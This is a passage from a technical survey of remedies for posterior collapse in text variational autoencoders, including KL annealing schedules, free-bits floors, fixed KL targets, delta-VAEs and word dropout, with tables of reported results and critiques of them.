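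The figure of 15.8 is probably too high, because the estimate of mutual information in these experiments seems to have a ceiling. Li and colleagues trained a Yahoo model with a floor under the KL term, and its reconstruction loss was 317.4 nats, close to the 316.8 of the model with β = 0.2. They estimated its mutual information at 8.5 nats, with a method that gave more than 9 nats for a plain autoencoder. But its KL term was only 12.1 nats, so the model with β = 0.2 had a KL term about 7 nats higher for almost the same reconstruction loss.

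A weight of 0.4 looks like a better compromise. The code holds several nats of information, and the NLL is 0.7 nats worse than the LSTM's on Yahoo and about equal on Yelp. The useful range is narrow, though, because by β = 0.6 the code holds almost no information.

Some researchers stop the annealing early and hold the KL weight β at a low value. *Natural Language Generation with Neural Variational Models* tested this on about 80,000 short sentences from SNLI, a corpus built from image captions. When β kept rising, the KL term fell to zero. Freezing β at about 0.05, where β times the KL term peaked, kept the latent code in use.

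With word dropout added, this model generated mostly grammatical and varied sentences from the prior. Its reconstructions scored 36.5 on BLEU-4, which measures overlap in sequences of up to four words on a scale of 0 to 100. A constant weight of 0.001 raised that score to 72.1, close to the plain autoencoder's 73.7, but many sentences generated from the prior were ungrammatical or meaningless. At β = 1, every sentence generated from the prior was "a man is sitting on a bench". The thesis reports no likelihoods for these models, so it is unknown how much the low weight worsened them.

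### Cyclical annealing

In *Cyclical Annealing Schedule*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2019) proposed repeating the warm-up several times. They describe two paths by which information about a sentence reaches the decoder. Path A goes through the encoder and the code, and Path B gives the decoder the true earlier words at every step. At the start of training the codes are poor, and at β = 1 the KL term keeps them that way. This blocks Path A, so the decoder learns to rely on Path B alone.

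A single warm-up opens Path A at the start. Its weakness, in their view, is that the encoder's distribution tends to shrink towards a point while β is low, so the decoder trains on codes unlike those it will receive later. Returning β to 0 after a period at 1 reopens the path with an encoder that has already trained on the full objective. For a run of T steps, the schedule is

β = f(τ) if τ ≤ R, otherwise 1, where τ = mod(t − 1, ⌈T/M⌉) / (T/M)

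Here M is the number of cycles, τ is the position within the current cycle, from 0 to 1, and R is the share of each cycle during which β rises. The function f increases from f(0) = 0 to f(R) = 1; the linear version is f(τ) = τ/R. With the defaults, M = 4 and R = 0.5, β in a 40,000-step run rises for 5,000 steps, stays at 1 for 5,000, then drops to 0 and starts again. Setting R = 0 gives ordinary training, and M = 1 with a small R gives a single warm-up.

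On the Penn Treebank, cycling β instead of warming it up once raised the KL term from 0.91 to 1.96 nats and lowered the reconstruction loss from 101.73 to 100.51. The negative ELBO barely changed, from 102.63 to 102.46. To check whether a lower average β explained the gain, Fu and colleagues also ran a single warm-up with β capped at 0.5. The KL term rose to 9.6 nats, but the negative ELBO worsened to 106.96.

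Fu and colleagues also cycled the learning rate, and tested its effect separately from that of cycling β. Whether or not the learning rate cycled, cycling β raised the KL term but changed the ELBO by only 0.02 nats. Cycling the learning rate improved the ELBO by 0.25 to 0.29 nats. They credit the better performance to the β cycle, which is right for the KL term and the reconstruction loss but not for the ELBO.

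The gains were clearer in dialogue. On a corpus of 2,400 telephone conversations, a VAE that generates replies from the preceding conversation kept 0.27 nats of KL with a single warm-up and 4.10 with cycling. In one example, the model trained with a single warm-up answered a remark about choosing a college with variations on "i'm not sure", while the cyclical model gave several different replies. Cycling also raised BLEU-4 precision, which measures overlap with real replies, from 0.185 to 0.234.

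Li and colleagues reran the schedule on the Penn Treebank using Fu and colleagues' default settings. The table shows their results beside the original ones. Fu and colleagues computed perplexity from the ELBO, so the two sets of results are directly comparable only in the last column.

| Model | KL term | Perplexity (estimated likelihood) | Perplexity (from the ELBO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Li and colleagues* | | | |
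| LSTM language model | – | 100.47 (exact) | – |
| VAE, ordinary training | 0.00 | 101.39 | 101.58 |
| VAE, single warm-up | 0.00 | 101.40 | 101.62 |
| VAE, cyclical | 1.37 | 108.97 | 111.03 |
| VAE, cyclical, plain SGD | 0.00 | 105.28 | 105.67 |
| *Fu and colleagues* | | | |
| VAE, single warm-up | 0.91 | – | 108.09 |
| VAE, cyclical | 1.96 | – | 107.25 |

The two reports agree more than they seem to. In both, cycling leaves one to two nats in the code and gives an ELBO-based perplexity between 107 and 111. They differ mainly in the baseline. Fu and colleagues compared cycling with a warm-up model at 108.09, whereas Li and colleagues' collapsed VAE reached 101.58, better than either cyclical model. Fu and colleagues did not report a result for a language model without a code, which would have shown this gap.

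Their weaker baseline may be due to how they trained it. They reported results from the last step of a 40-epoch run, while Li and colleagues cut the learning rate and eventually stopped when validation loss no longer improved. The optimiser also mattered. The cyclical model collapsed completely with plain SGD, which Li and colleagues used for their other models.

The KL term can't explain why the cyclical model in the rerun did so badly. Its reconstruction loss was 101.85 nats, higher than the collapsed VAE's 101.27, so its decoder did worse even with information from the code. The collapsed SGD version was also worse than the ordinary VAE. Repeated cycles seem to have left the decoder less well trained. The result was similar on Yahoo, where the cyclical model had a KL term of 2.83 nats and a perplexity of 66.93, against 61.52 for ordinary training.

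The rerun did confirm that the codes are useful as features. A linear classifier trained on the cyclical model's codes for 100 labelled Yelp reviews identified sentiment with 78.1% accuracy, compared with 58.9% for the ordinary VAE's codes and 78.4% for a plain autoencoder's.

### Combinations and easier data

Annealing works best when combined with a remedy that improves the encoder. In He and colleagues' experiments, it improved both aggressive training and the SA-VAE. On the Penn Treebank, annealing alone ended with a KL term of zero, as did pretraining the encoder and then training on the full ELBO. Combining pretraining with annealing gave a perplexity of 97.74, compared with 100.47 for the plain LSTM, and this improvement came from a code of about one nat.

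Annealing can also work better on easier data. He et al. note that earlier work found it unable to prevent collapse on complex text with very large LSTM decoders. Bowman et al. got a VAE with an ordinary decoder to use its code, but the decoder had only 191 LSTM units and the model also needed word dropout. On the short sentences of SNLI, the single warm-up used by Li et al. kept 1.42 nats in the code, although the same schedule led to collapse on the Penn Treebank and Yahoo. Decoder size can't fully explain the difference, because the SNLI decoder had 512 units and the Penn Treebank decoder had 256. The code didn't improve the fit to SNLI, where the VAE's perplexity was 21.50 and the LSTM's was 21.44.

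Small models and short sentences do not prevent collapse by themselves. The SNLI runs in *Natural Language Generation with Neural Variational Models* used LSTMs with only 100 units and cut sentences at ten words, yet the KL term fell to zero unless annealing stopped early. The sigmoid schedule there would have raised β from 0.05 to 0.95 between steps 3,000 and 6,000, little more than one pass through the training set, whereas Li and colleagues spread the rise over ten passes. The SNLI runs also used Adam, while Li and colleagues used plain SGD in their warm-up.

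## Free bits and other floors on the KL term

Annealing ends with the full KL penalty, which can then remove the information the code has gained. A floor on the KL term instead exempts the first few nats of KL divergence from the penalty throughout training.

### The free-bits objective

Kingma and colleagues proposed such an objective, called free bits, for their 24-layer image VAE. They divide the dimensions of the code into K groups and maximise

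average of E[log p(x|z)] − Σⱼ max(λ, average KLⱼ)

Both averages are taken over the current training batch. KLⱼ is the KL divergence between the encoder's distribution and the prior for group j, and λ is the floor in nats. In their image model, a group was typically a feature map, a grid of code values that share parameters. In a text VAE, each dimension can be its own group.

Like annealing, free bits is meant to stop the encoder from settling at the prior early in training, but it needs no schedule because its objective stays the same throughout. Kingma and colleagues tried floors from 0.125 to 8 nats per group, and those between 0.125 and 2 improved the score on CIFAR-10 photographs by more than 0.1 bits per pixel.

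With a 32-dimensional code and a floor of 0.125 nats per dimension, the objective subtracts 0.125 for a dimension whose average KL is 0.05. It would subtract the same amount at 0.04 or 0.12, so the KL term has no gradient there and doesn't pull the dimension towards the prior. For a dimension at 0.30, the objective subtracts the full 0.30 and the usual KL gradient applies. The whole code can hold up to 32 × 0.125 = 4 nats without increasing the KL penalty.

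Free bits can make using the code better than ignoring it. Suppose an autoregressive decoder fits the data perfectly without the code. Its reconstruction loss is the entropy H(data), and the floors add 4 nats, so the total loss is H(data) + 4. If the code holds 4 nats of information spread evenly over the dimensions, and the codes of the whole dataset match the prior, the reconstruction loss can fall to H(data) − 4 and the total to H(data). Using the code can therefore lower the loss by up to 4 nats, whereas under the ordinary ELBO it could at best match the loss from ignoring the code.

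Free bits subtracts at least the true KL divergence from the reconstruction term, so its objective never exceeds the ELBO and is still a lower bound on log p(x). An objective with a KL weight below 1 lacks this guarantee. However, Pelsmaeker and Aziz object in *Effective Estimation of Deep Generative Language Models* (2019) that free bits does not optimise a proper ELBO below the floor, because the KL term is missing. They are right about the gradient, which is the same below the floor as that of an autoencoder with sampling noise.

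When the prior is fixed, the KL term depends only on the encoder's weights. A floor on this term therefore changes the encoder's updates directly and affects the decoder's updates only through the codes the decoder receives.

Another objection to free bits is that the gradient jumps at the floor. With a floor of 0.125, a dimension with σ = 1 reaches the floor at μ = 0.5, where the KL gradient with respect to μ jumps from 0 to 0.5. Razavi and colleagues reported that this made optimisation difficult in their experiments. Soft free bits, from Chen and colleagues, avoids the jump by raising a weight on the KL term in small steps when the KL is above a target range and lowering it when the KL is below. This adds three settings to tune besides the target.

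### One floor or thirty-two

The floor can also apply to the whole code, as max(λ, total KL). With a floor of 4 nats on a 32-dimensional code, one dimension could hold all 4 nats while the other 31 stay at the prior. If the pooled codes match the prior, a dimension with posterior standard deviation σ holds −ln σ nats, so holding 4 nats takes a σ of 0.018. With a separate floor of 0.125 nats on each dimension, a σ of 0.88 in every dimension meets every floor.

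Li and colleagues, who also reran cyclical annealing, compared the two versions on the Penn Treebank. The plain LSTM's perplexity was 100.47.

| Floor | Total free nats | Perplexity | Reconstruction loss | KL term | Active units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole code | 3 | 99.62 | 98.52 | 2.95 | 3 |
| Each dimension | 3 | 100.50 | 99.94 | 2.96 | 32 |
| Whole code | 7 | 102.82 | 95.63 | 7.05 | 4 |
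| Each dimension | 7 | 104.06 | 98.97 | 6.74 | 32 |

At nearly the same KL, the single floor gave a lower reconstruction loss and a better perplexity. The 32 active units under separate floors show that the information is spread across the dimensions, not that the code holds more of it. With 3 free nats, each dimension's share is 0.094 nats, which requires a variance of about 0.17 in the encoder's means, far above the 0.01 threshold for an active unit.

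### Meeting the floor without information

A KL term at the floor doesn't guarantee an informative code. An encoder that returns μ = 0.5 and σ = 1 in all 32 dimensions for every sentence meets the 4-nat floor exactly, but all 4 nats come from the mismatch between the aggregate posterior and the prior, and the mutual information between the sentence and the code is zero.

Free bits doesn't favour this encoder over a fully collapsed one, since the objective subtracts 4 nats in both cases. The floor removes the pull towards the prior, but only the decoder's error signal can push the encoder away from the prior, and that signal is weak as long as the decoder ignores the code.

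In Li and colleagues' Penn Treebank runs, the estimated mutual information between the text and the latent code accounted for most of the KL term. With floors of 2 to 9 nats on the whole code, the KL term ended between 1.99 and 8.93 nats and the estimated mutual information between 1.91 and 7.22.

A latent code can carry information about the sentence without improving reconstruction. On Yahoo, a floor of 2 nats on the KL term gave a mutual information of 1.98 nats between sentence and code, but the reconstruction loss was 329.6, slightly worse than the collapsed VAE's 329.1. Either the information was of little use for predicting words, or the decoder was less well trained.

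### Minimum desired rate

Pelsmaeker and Aziz turned the floor into an explicit constraint, which they call the minimum desired rate (MDR). The model maximises the ELBO subject to the average KL being above a target r. The standard way to handle such a constraint is to add a multiplier u, which is never negative:

ELBO − u · (r − average KL)

This is the same as training with a KL weight of 1 − u. While the KL is below the target, u increases, so the weight falls. The weight can become negative, and the objective then rewards a higher KL. Once the KL exceeds the target, u falls and the weight returns towards 1. (The update printed in the paper has the opposite sign, which would drive the KL away from its target.) Unlike free bits, this method pushes the KL up, but while the decoder still ignores the code, it rewards a constant shift as much as it rewards information.

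They compared MDR with other methods on a version of the Penn Treebank with a vocabulary of about 25,600 words. The decoder was a two-layer GRU, a recurrent network similar to an LSTM but with fewer gates, and the latent code had 32 dimensions. For each method, they searched automatically for the best settings by training 25 models to convergence, then trained five models with those settings.

The accuracy gap in the table is the number of percentage points by which next-word accuracy drops when the decoder gets a code from the prior instead of the encoder. It directly measures whether the decoder uses the code. InfoVAE adds a penalty on the mismatch between the pooled codes and the prior. LagVAE maximises a bound on mutual information while limiting that mismatch and the loss in ELBO.

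| Method | Perplexity | KL term | Active units | Accuracy gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model without a code | 107.1 | – | – | – |
| VAE, ordinary training | 105.7 | 0.0 | 0 | 0.0 |
| KL annealing | 103.7 | 3.3 | 17 | 6.0 |
| Annealed word dropout | 102.5 | 0.0 | 0 | 0.0 |
| MDR | 102.1 | 5.0 | 13 | 6.2 |
| Free bits, whole code | 101.9 | 5.0 | 14 | 5.8 |
| Constant KL weight of 0.66 | 101.7 | 5.3 | 11 | 6.1 |
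| LagVAE | 101.6 | 6.5 | 24 | 6.9 |
| Soft free bits | 101.0 | 6.4 | 18 | 7.0 |
| InfoVAE | 100.8 | 4.3 | 10 | 5.2 |

*Averages over five runs on the validation set. The standard deviations of the perplexities are between 0.3 and 0.8.*

The methods that keep 4 to 7 nats in the code differ by little more than the variation between runs. Much of their advantage over the plain language model may not come from the code. Annealed word dropout, which hides all the earlier words at first and gradually reduces the share hidden to zero, reached 102.5 with a code that carried no information. The collapsed VAE also beat the plain model by 1.4 points. The best model that used its code was only 1.7 points better than annealed word dropout.

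A constant KL weight of 0.66 kept 5.3 nats in the latent code here, whereas a weight of 0.6 kept only 0.3 nats on Yahoo in He and colleagues' runs. Pelsmaeker and Aziz doubt that such settings transfer between datasets, and they prefer a target in nats because it is easier to interpret and search over. They also found that InfoVAE and LagVAE performed poorly without careful tuning.

At targets from 5 to 50 nats, free bits and minimum desired rate (MDR) had essentially the same perplexity, which worsened quickly beyond 20 nats. MDR reached its targets earlier in training, and free bits never reached the high ones. This fits how the methods work, since under free bits the KL rises only as far as the decoder's error signal can raise it.

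On the Penn Treebank test set, MDR with a 5-nat target reached a perplexity of 81.5, against 84.5 for the plain language model. It did less well on He and colleagues' larger corpora, with an NLL of 328.1 on Yahoo and 357.5 on Yelp, against 328.0 and 358.1 for the plain LSTM. Aggressive encoder training had done better, with 326.7 and 355.9.

### A fixed KL target

Prokhorov, Shareghi and colleagues (2019), in *On the Importance of the Kullback-Leibler Divergence Term in Variational Autoencoders*, penalise any departure from a target C, in either direction:

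E[log p(x|z)] − β · |KL − C|

"On the Importance of the Kullback-Leibler Divergence Term in Variational Autoencoders for Text ..." (Prokhorov et al., 2019) replaces the KL term in the ELBO with the penalty β|KL − C|, where C is a target KL, and sets β to 1. When the KL is above C, the gradient is the same as that of the ordinary ELBO. When it is below C, each additional nat of KL reduces the penalty by one nat. With LSTM, GRU and convolutional decoders, the final KL was always within 1 nat of the target.

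The table shows the effect of the extra KL for the LSTM decoder on three corpora. Each cell gives the reconstruction loss, followed by the negative ELBO, which is the sum of that loss and the KL term.

| Target C | Children's books | Wikipedia | Web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 62 / 65 | 81 / 84 | 77 / 80 |
| 15 | 53 / 68 | 70 / 85 | 67 / 82 |
| 100 | 32 / 131 | 17 / 117 | 22 / 122 |

Going from 3 to 15 nats lowered the reconstruction loss by 9 to 11 nats, almost as much as it raised the KL. Going from 15 to 100 nats lowered it by only 21 to 53, so the ELBO became much worse.

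The same experiments can be used to check for the constant-shift loophole. If an encoder reached 3 nats by giving every sentence the same shift, the mean of its pooled codes would have a squared length of 6. At C = 3, the measured squared length was between 0.00 and 0.05. At C = 100, the pooled codes drifted from the prior by at least 8 nats on Yelp and 5 on Yahoo with the GRU decoder, but this was still a small part of the KL.

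The target also affected the text the models generated from the prior. At C = 3, sentences were plausible but repetitive, and nearby codes often gave exactly the same sentence. At C = 100, they were varied but incoherent. Prokhorov and colleagues also trained an LSTM language model on generated sentences and measured its NLL on human ones. They used nucleus sampling to generate the sentences, drawing each word from the smallest set of likely words that together hold 90% of the probability. On Wikipedia, the NLL was 89.8 nats at C = 3, 89.3 at C = 15 and 96.5 at C = 100. They suggest that a high target worsens generation because the decoder trains on codes that differ from those drawn from the prior.

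### Distributions that cannot match the prior

The choice of distributions can also impose a floor, with no change to the ELBO. If the encoder's σ is fixed at 0.5 and the prior's at 1, the two distributions can never be equal, and the KL per dimension is 0.32 + μ²/2 nats. Razavi and colleagues call the minimum, here 0.32 nats, the committed rate δ, and models of this kind δ-VAEs.

The encoder can still minimize the KL by returning μ = 0 for every sentence, which makes the code uninformative. But adding information now raises the KL by less than usual. If the encoder's means vary across sentences with a variance of 0.75, the codes pooled over all sentences can match the prior. The KL and the mutual information are then both 0.69 nats, although the KL has risen by only 0.375. With a perfect autoregressive decoder, a model that uses the code can therefore match the loss of a plain language model,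 while the loss of one that ignores the code is 0.32 nats higher.

Their main design has one code per time step. The prior links neighbouring codes, so that each is α times the previous one plus noise, while the encoder draws each code independently given the input. An independent distribution cannot reproduce this correlation, which gives a lower bound on the KL:

KL ≥ ½ Σₖ [(n − 2) ln(1 + αₖ²) − ln(1 − αₖ²)]

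Here n is the sequence length, and the sum runs over the dimensions of each code. With n = 20 and one dimension, the bound is 2.15 nats for α = 0.5 and 6.2 nats for α = 0.9.

"Preventing Posterior Collapse with delta-VAEs" restricts the encoder so that the code at each step depends only on later parts of the input, since the decoder already receives the earlier parts. This often worked better than letting the code depend on the whole input.

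On CIFAR-10, the δ-VAE of Razavi and colleagues reached 2.83 bits per dimension, the same as their autoregressive decoder without a code. To reach this result, they trained an additional prior to match the pooled codes, without letting it influence the encoder or decoder. The additional prior cut the KL by about 30 bits per image, more than half, at the same performance. So more than half of the original KL came from mismatch between the pooled codes and the original prior, not from information about the image. They warn that δ-VAEs can be especially prone to such a mismatch, which makes codes drawn from the original prior less reliable.

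A prior with several peaks works similarly, because a single Gaussian cannot match it. Pelsmaeker and Aziz tested a learned mixture of 100 Gaussians. Without MDR, it kept about 2.5 nats in the code. With a 5-nat target, it activated all 32 units, compared with 13 for the standard prior, but perplexity barely changed (81.4 against 81.5). The mixture improved the NLL from 328.1 to 327.5 on Yahoo but worsened it from 357.5 to 359.5 on Yelp.

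Other models place the code on the surface of a sphere. Their prior is uniform over the sphere, and the encoder returns a von Mises-Fisher distribution, the counterpart of a Gaussian on a sphere, with a mean direction and a concentration κ. The distribution is uniform when κ = 0. If κ is fixed above 0, the KL is the same positive value for every sentence, whatever the mean direction. On a sphere in three dimensions, κ = 5 gives a KL of 1.30 nats.

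Such a model can't collapse to a zero KL, but its encoder can still give every sentence the same direction. A constant KL also gives a complicated sentence no more room in the code than a simple one, which is why Razavi and colleagues present the δ-VAE as more flexible.

Generation from the uniform prior can suffer too. The KL is constant, so any part of it that is not mutual information must be mismatch between the pooled codes and the prior. If a strong decoder gains little from the code, the pooled codes may leave part of the sphere nearly empty, and the decoder will have hardly trained on codes drawn from there.

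### Pretraining the encoder

With any of these floors, the code is still uninformative when the decoder starts to learn. Li and colleagues combined a floor with an encoder that had been pretrained to be informative. Pretraining without the floor had led straight to collapse.

Free bits alone would not protect such an encoder either. An autoencoder has no reason to keep its codes near the prior, so the KL starts far above the floor, where the full penalty applies. They therefore added a warm-up, which gave this procedure:

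1. Train the encoder and decoder without the KL term until they converge.
2. Keep the encoder and replace the decoder with a randomly initialised one. Keeping the pretrained decoder gave a worse perplexity in preliminary tests.
3. Train both with a separate free-bits floor for each dimension, and raise the weight on the KL term linearly from 0 to 1 over the first ten epochs.

The paper's formula applies the floor λ to each of the 32 dimensions, but its results fit only if λ is the total across all of them. Each dimension's floor is then λ/32, or 0.125 nats at λ = 4, as in the worked example above. If each dimension had a floor of 4 nats, the first 128 nats would be free and the model would be close to a plain autoencoder, which had a reconstruction loss of 70.4 nats. The reported loss at λ = 4 is instead 96.9, and the KL term is 4.99. For every λ from 2 to 9, the KL ends between 1.2 and 1.5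 times λ.

These are the Penn Treebank results:

| Model | Estimated NLL | Perplexity | Negative ELBO | KL term | Active units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM language model | 101.04 (exact) | 100.47 | – | – | – |
| VAE, ordinary training | 101.23 | 101.39 | 101.27 | 0.00 | 0 |
| VAE, aggressive training | 100.89 | 99.83 | 101.19 | 0.93 | 4 |
| Pretrained encoder | 101.42 | 102.26 | 101.46 | 0.00 | 0 |
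| Pretrained encoder and warm-up | 100.43 | 97.74 | 100.68 | 1.01 | 2 |
| All three, λ = 2 | 100.41 | 97.65 | 101.38 | 2.65 | 32 |
| All three, λ = 4 | 100.08 | 96.17 | 101.90 | 4.99 | 32 |
| All three, λ = 8 | 100.51 | 98.07 | 103.56 | 10.95 | 32 |

The best model beat the LSTM by 0.96 nats per sentence. Pretraining and warm-up without a floor gained 0.61 nats of that, so the floor mainly helped by keeping more information in the code. The tables don't show the variation across random seeds, which matters for differences of a few tenths of a nat.

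Li and colleagues' full results include exceptions to their claim that their method consistently beats all the baselines on perplexity. On the Penn Treebank, the method's perplexity was 100.60 at λ = 7 and 100.71 at λ = 9, slightly worse than the LSTM's. On the short sentences of SNLI, it beat the LSTM only for λ up to 4, and its best perplexity was 21.07, against the LSTM's 21.44.

The method was more robust on Yahoo, where every λ from 2 to 9 gave a perplexity between 59.2 and 59.6, against 60.75 for the LSTM and 59.77 for aggressive training. The best setting, λ = 6, kept 12.1 nats in the code and beat the LSTM by 2.0 nats. Without pretraining, free bits with a single floor did worse than the LSTM at every setting, with perplexities of 62.6 to 63.3. At a target of 5 nats, its NLL was 330.6, against 328.1 for MDR. Either MDR's smoother gradient helps on this corpus or the two groups trained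 their models differently.

It is unclear how much the method depends on separate floors. Without pretraining, a single floor did better than separate floors on the Penn Treebank, and the paper doesn't report a run that combined a single floor with pretraining.

Li and colleagues also checked whether the model was copying its training data. They drew 300 sentences from the prior and found the closest training sentence to each. The average edit distance was 14.1 words, slightly more than the collapsed VAE's 13.7, so they found no sign of copying.

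### Better perplexity with a worse ELBO

The model with λ = 4 had the best perplexity in the table, but its negative ELBO was 0.63 nats worse than that of the collapsed VAE. The ELBO equals log p(x) minus the encoder's error, so the negative ELBO exceeds the NLL by that error. Using the estimated NLL, the difference is 0.04 nats for the collapsed VAE and 1.82 nats for the λ = 4 model. The λ = 4 model's estimated NLL is 1.15 nats lower, but its encoder error is about 1.78 nats larger, so its ELBO is worse.

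Li and colleagues computed perplexity from the NLL, which they estimated with 1,000 importance samples per sentence. The λ = 4 model's perplexity would be 104.51 if computed from the ELBO, worse than the plain LSTM's. The encoder error grows as the code carries more information, from 0.97 nats at λ = 2 to 3.05 at λ = 8. The ELBO therefore falls steadily between those settings, while the likelihood is best in the middle.

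Pelsmaeker and Aziz give the same warning about evaluation. For models that use the latent code, their perplexity estimates differed by up to 5 points between one sample and 1,000, but by only about 0.1 between 100 and 1,000.

Li and colleagues conclude that the ELBO may be a poor substitute for the likelihood. It is clearly a poor one for ranking models whose codes carry different amounts of information. But a tighter bound does not prevent collapse. When they trained on the importance-weighted bound with ten samples per sentence, perplexity improved to between 99.7 and 100.0, but the KL term was still zero, with or without a pretrained encoder.

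### An argument against free bits

*A Stochastic Latent Variable Generalization of Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures* (Giakoumoglou, Giakoumoglou and Stathaki, 2026) describes an image model that deliberately has no floor on the KL term. The model predicts a representation of the hidden parts of an image from a representation of the visible parts, and uses a 128-dimensional latent code for what the visible parts leave undetermined. During training, the encoder sees both parts, while a learned prior sees only the visible parts and supplies the codes at test time.

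The paper rejects free bits "for structural rather than empirical reasons". It argues that in an ordinary VAE the code is the decoder's only source of information, so forcing every dimension to be active helps reconstruction. The paper's predictor also sees the visible part of the image, so, on this argument, forcing more into the code than the predictor can use would add noise. The paper relies instead on a learned prior, which can move towards the encoder's distributions and so lower the KL without making the code uninformative.

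In a text VAE with an autoregressive decoder, the earlier words are the same kind of second source. By this argument, free bits should work poorly there, and the weak Yahoo results without pretraining are consistent with that. But with a pretrained encoder and a warm-up, floors improved the likelihood on the same corpus. Free bits also does less than the argument implies, since it only stops penalising a dimension below the floor and doesn't force it to become active.

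A learned prior is also not enough to keep a text VAE from ignoring its code. It can remove the mismatch part of the KL, but a perfect autoregressive decoder still gains nothing by using the code. The image model has more to gain because it predicts the hidden patches together rather than one after another, so information about the content of the hidden region can improve many predictions at once, as it did for Bowman's inputless decoder.

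## Restricting the decoder and tying it to the code

Annealing the KL term or setting a floor on it reduces the penalty for storing information in the code, but the decoder still receives all the earlier words. Other remedies act on the decoder. Some hide part of the earlier text from it, and others keep all of the text but change the model or the training loss so that the code contributes more.

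### Word dropout

Bowman and colleagues use word dropout, which replaces a random fraction of the decoder's input words with the unknown-word token. The decoder must still predict every word, including the ones replaced. The keep rate k is the fraction of input words left in place, so k = 1 is ordinary training and k = 0 gives the inputless decoder from their Penn Treebank experiments. Standard dropout on the word vectors did not make their model use the code.

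*Learning to Drop Out* derives what word dropout does to the objective. If dᵢ is the probability of hiding the word just before position i, training maximises

ELBO − E[ Σᵢ dᵢ · log( p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁, z) / p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₂, z) ) ]

The log-ratio measures how much the previous word helps predict the next one, given the earlier words and the code. The model can reduce this penalty by learning to predict more from the remaining words or by storing the missing information in the code. The formula is a simplification because, in practice, a hidden word is missing from all later predictions, not only the next one.

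Word dropout makes the code worth using by training the model on a harder task than the one that determines the likelihood. In the corpus of two equally likely sentences, "a a" and "b b", if training hides the first word half the time, an autoregressive decoder without a code loses 0.69 nats on the first word and an average of 0.35 on the second, or 1.04 in total. With the Gaussian encoder from the earlier example, the total is about 0.85, so using the code is better. But no words are hidden at evaluation, where the model with the code loses 0.79 nats and the model without one loses 0.69.

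*Deep Latent-Variable Models for Text Generation* shows that the KL term grows as the keep rate falls. Lowering the keep rate also makes the text less fluent. When the decoder sees no earlier words, it can't match one word to the next, and Bowman and colleagues found that its samples were no longer plausible English.

A moderate rate of word dropout can improve the fit to text. *Deep Latent-Variable Models for Text Generation* explains this as smoothing. The decoder learns to predict from many incomplete contexts, much as older n-gram models combine predictions from longer and shorter word sequences. The benefit therefore doesn't have to come from the code, and Pelsmaeker and Aziz's annealed word dropout improved perplexity with an empty code.

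Word dropout also doesn't reliably prevent collapse. Qian and Cheung (2019), in *Enhancing Variational Autoencoders with Mutual Information Neural Estimation for Text Generation*, hid half of the earlier words and annealed the KL weight over ten epochs. The KL term still ended at 0.03 nats on the Penn Treebank and 0.63 on Yahoo.

### Learning which words to hide

Uniform dropout hides a predictable "the" as often as an informative verb. *Learning to Drop Out* (2022) trains a second network, the adversary, to hide the words that the decoder relies on most:

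1. An LSTM reads the sentence and outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each word.
2. The adversary samples a score for each word from that Gaussian and hides the K words with the lowest scores. K is a fixed share of the sentence length, since otherwise the best strategy would be to hide everything.
3. The VAE's parameters change to raise the objective, and the adversary's change to lower it.

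A penalty keeps the scores close to a standard Gaussian. When the penalty is very strong, the scores are pure noise and the method reduces to uniform dropout. The trained adversary hid mostly verbs, nouns and interjections, and rarely punctuation or determiners. On Yahoo it often hid question words such as "what" and "how".

| Training | Yahoo | Yelp | Penn Treebank | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
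| No word dropout | 328.8 (4.2) | 356.4 (2.3) | 102.6 (1.1) | 34.61 (0.06) |
| Uniform dropout | 329.5 (14.4) | 354.2 (5.9) | 101.4 (5.1) | 33.82 (6.04) |
| Adversarial dropout | 328.4 (14.4) | 354.2 (6.5) | 99.7 (5.1) | 32.66 (8.01) |

*Negative ELBO in nats, with the KL term in brackets, averaged over five random seeds.*

Adversarial dropout achieved a lower negative ELBO than uniform dropout by 1.1 to 1.7 nats on three corpora and tied with it on Yelp. The standard deviations were between 0.1 and 0.4, so these gains are small but probably real. With either kind of dropout, the code held far more information than it did without dropout.

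The paper argues that the better fit supports its account that hiding words forces information into the code. But the comparison includes no plain language model trained with word dropout, so smoothing could explain part of the improvement. The mutual information estimates also call for caution, because on Yahoo they were 13.6 nats for both kinds of dropout, above the maximum of ln 100,000, or 11.5 nats, for a corpus of 100,000 training texts.

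### A limited window of earlier words

A decoder can also receive every recent word but none of the distant ones. Yang, Hu and colleagues built such a decoder in *Improved Variational Autoencoders for Text Modeling using Dilated Convolutions* (2017) to test whether collapse depends on how much context the decoder has.

A convolutional layer with filter size k computes its output at each position from k inputs. With dilation d, those inputs lie d positions apart, so a few layers with increasing dilations can cover a long stretch of text. Shifting the input ensures that each prediction depends only on earlier words. The number of words in the window is

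(k − 1) · Σd + 1

where the sum runs over the layers' dilations. With k = 3 and dilations of 1, 2 and 4, the window is 2 × 7 + 1 = 15 words. Adding layers with dilations of 8 and 16 extends it to 63. Repeating that stack of five gives 125 words, and a third copy gives 187.

Yang and colleagues trained each decoder on Yahoo with and without a latent code. The VAEs had an LSTM encoder and an annealed KL weight, and the convolutional decoders used no word dropout. A third version started from an encoder pretrained as a language model.

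| Decoder | No code | VAE | VAE, pretrained encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15-word window | 345.3 | 337.8 (13.3) | 335.9 (13.9) |
| 63-word window | 338.3 | 336.2 (11.8) | 334.6 (12.6) |
| 125-word window | 335.4 | 333.9 (6.7) | 332.1 (10.0) |
| 187-word window | 336.5 | 336.5 (0.7) | 335.8 (3.8) |
| LSTM | 334.9 | 342.1 (0.0) | 339.2 (0.0) |

*Test loss on Yahoo in nats, with the KL term in brackets. The VAE figures are negative ELBOs.*

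With the ordinary encoder, the code improved the loss by 7.5 nats at 15 words, 2.1 at 63, 1.5 at 125 and nothing at 187. The KL term also fell at each step. On Yelp, the gains were 5.6, 3.5, 1.6 and 0.5 nats. The VAE figures are upper bounds on the loss, so the real gains are at least this large.

Each nat of KL also lowered the reconstruction loss by less as the window grew. At 15 words, a KL term of 13.3 nats lowered the loss by 20.8 nats, a ratio of about 1.6. The ratio fell to about 1.2 at 63 and 125 words and 1.0 at 187. The coding argument predicts this decline, since the ratio for a perfect autoregressive decoder can be at most 1.

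This is the most direct test of the idea that strong decoders cause collapse, because the decoders differ in little except size. However, the decoder grew from 3 convolutional blocks to 15 as its context window widened, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of context from that of depth.

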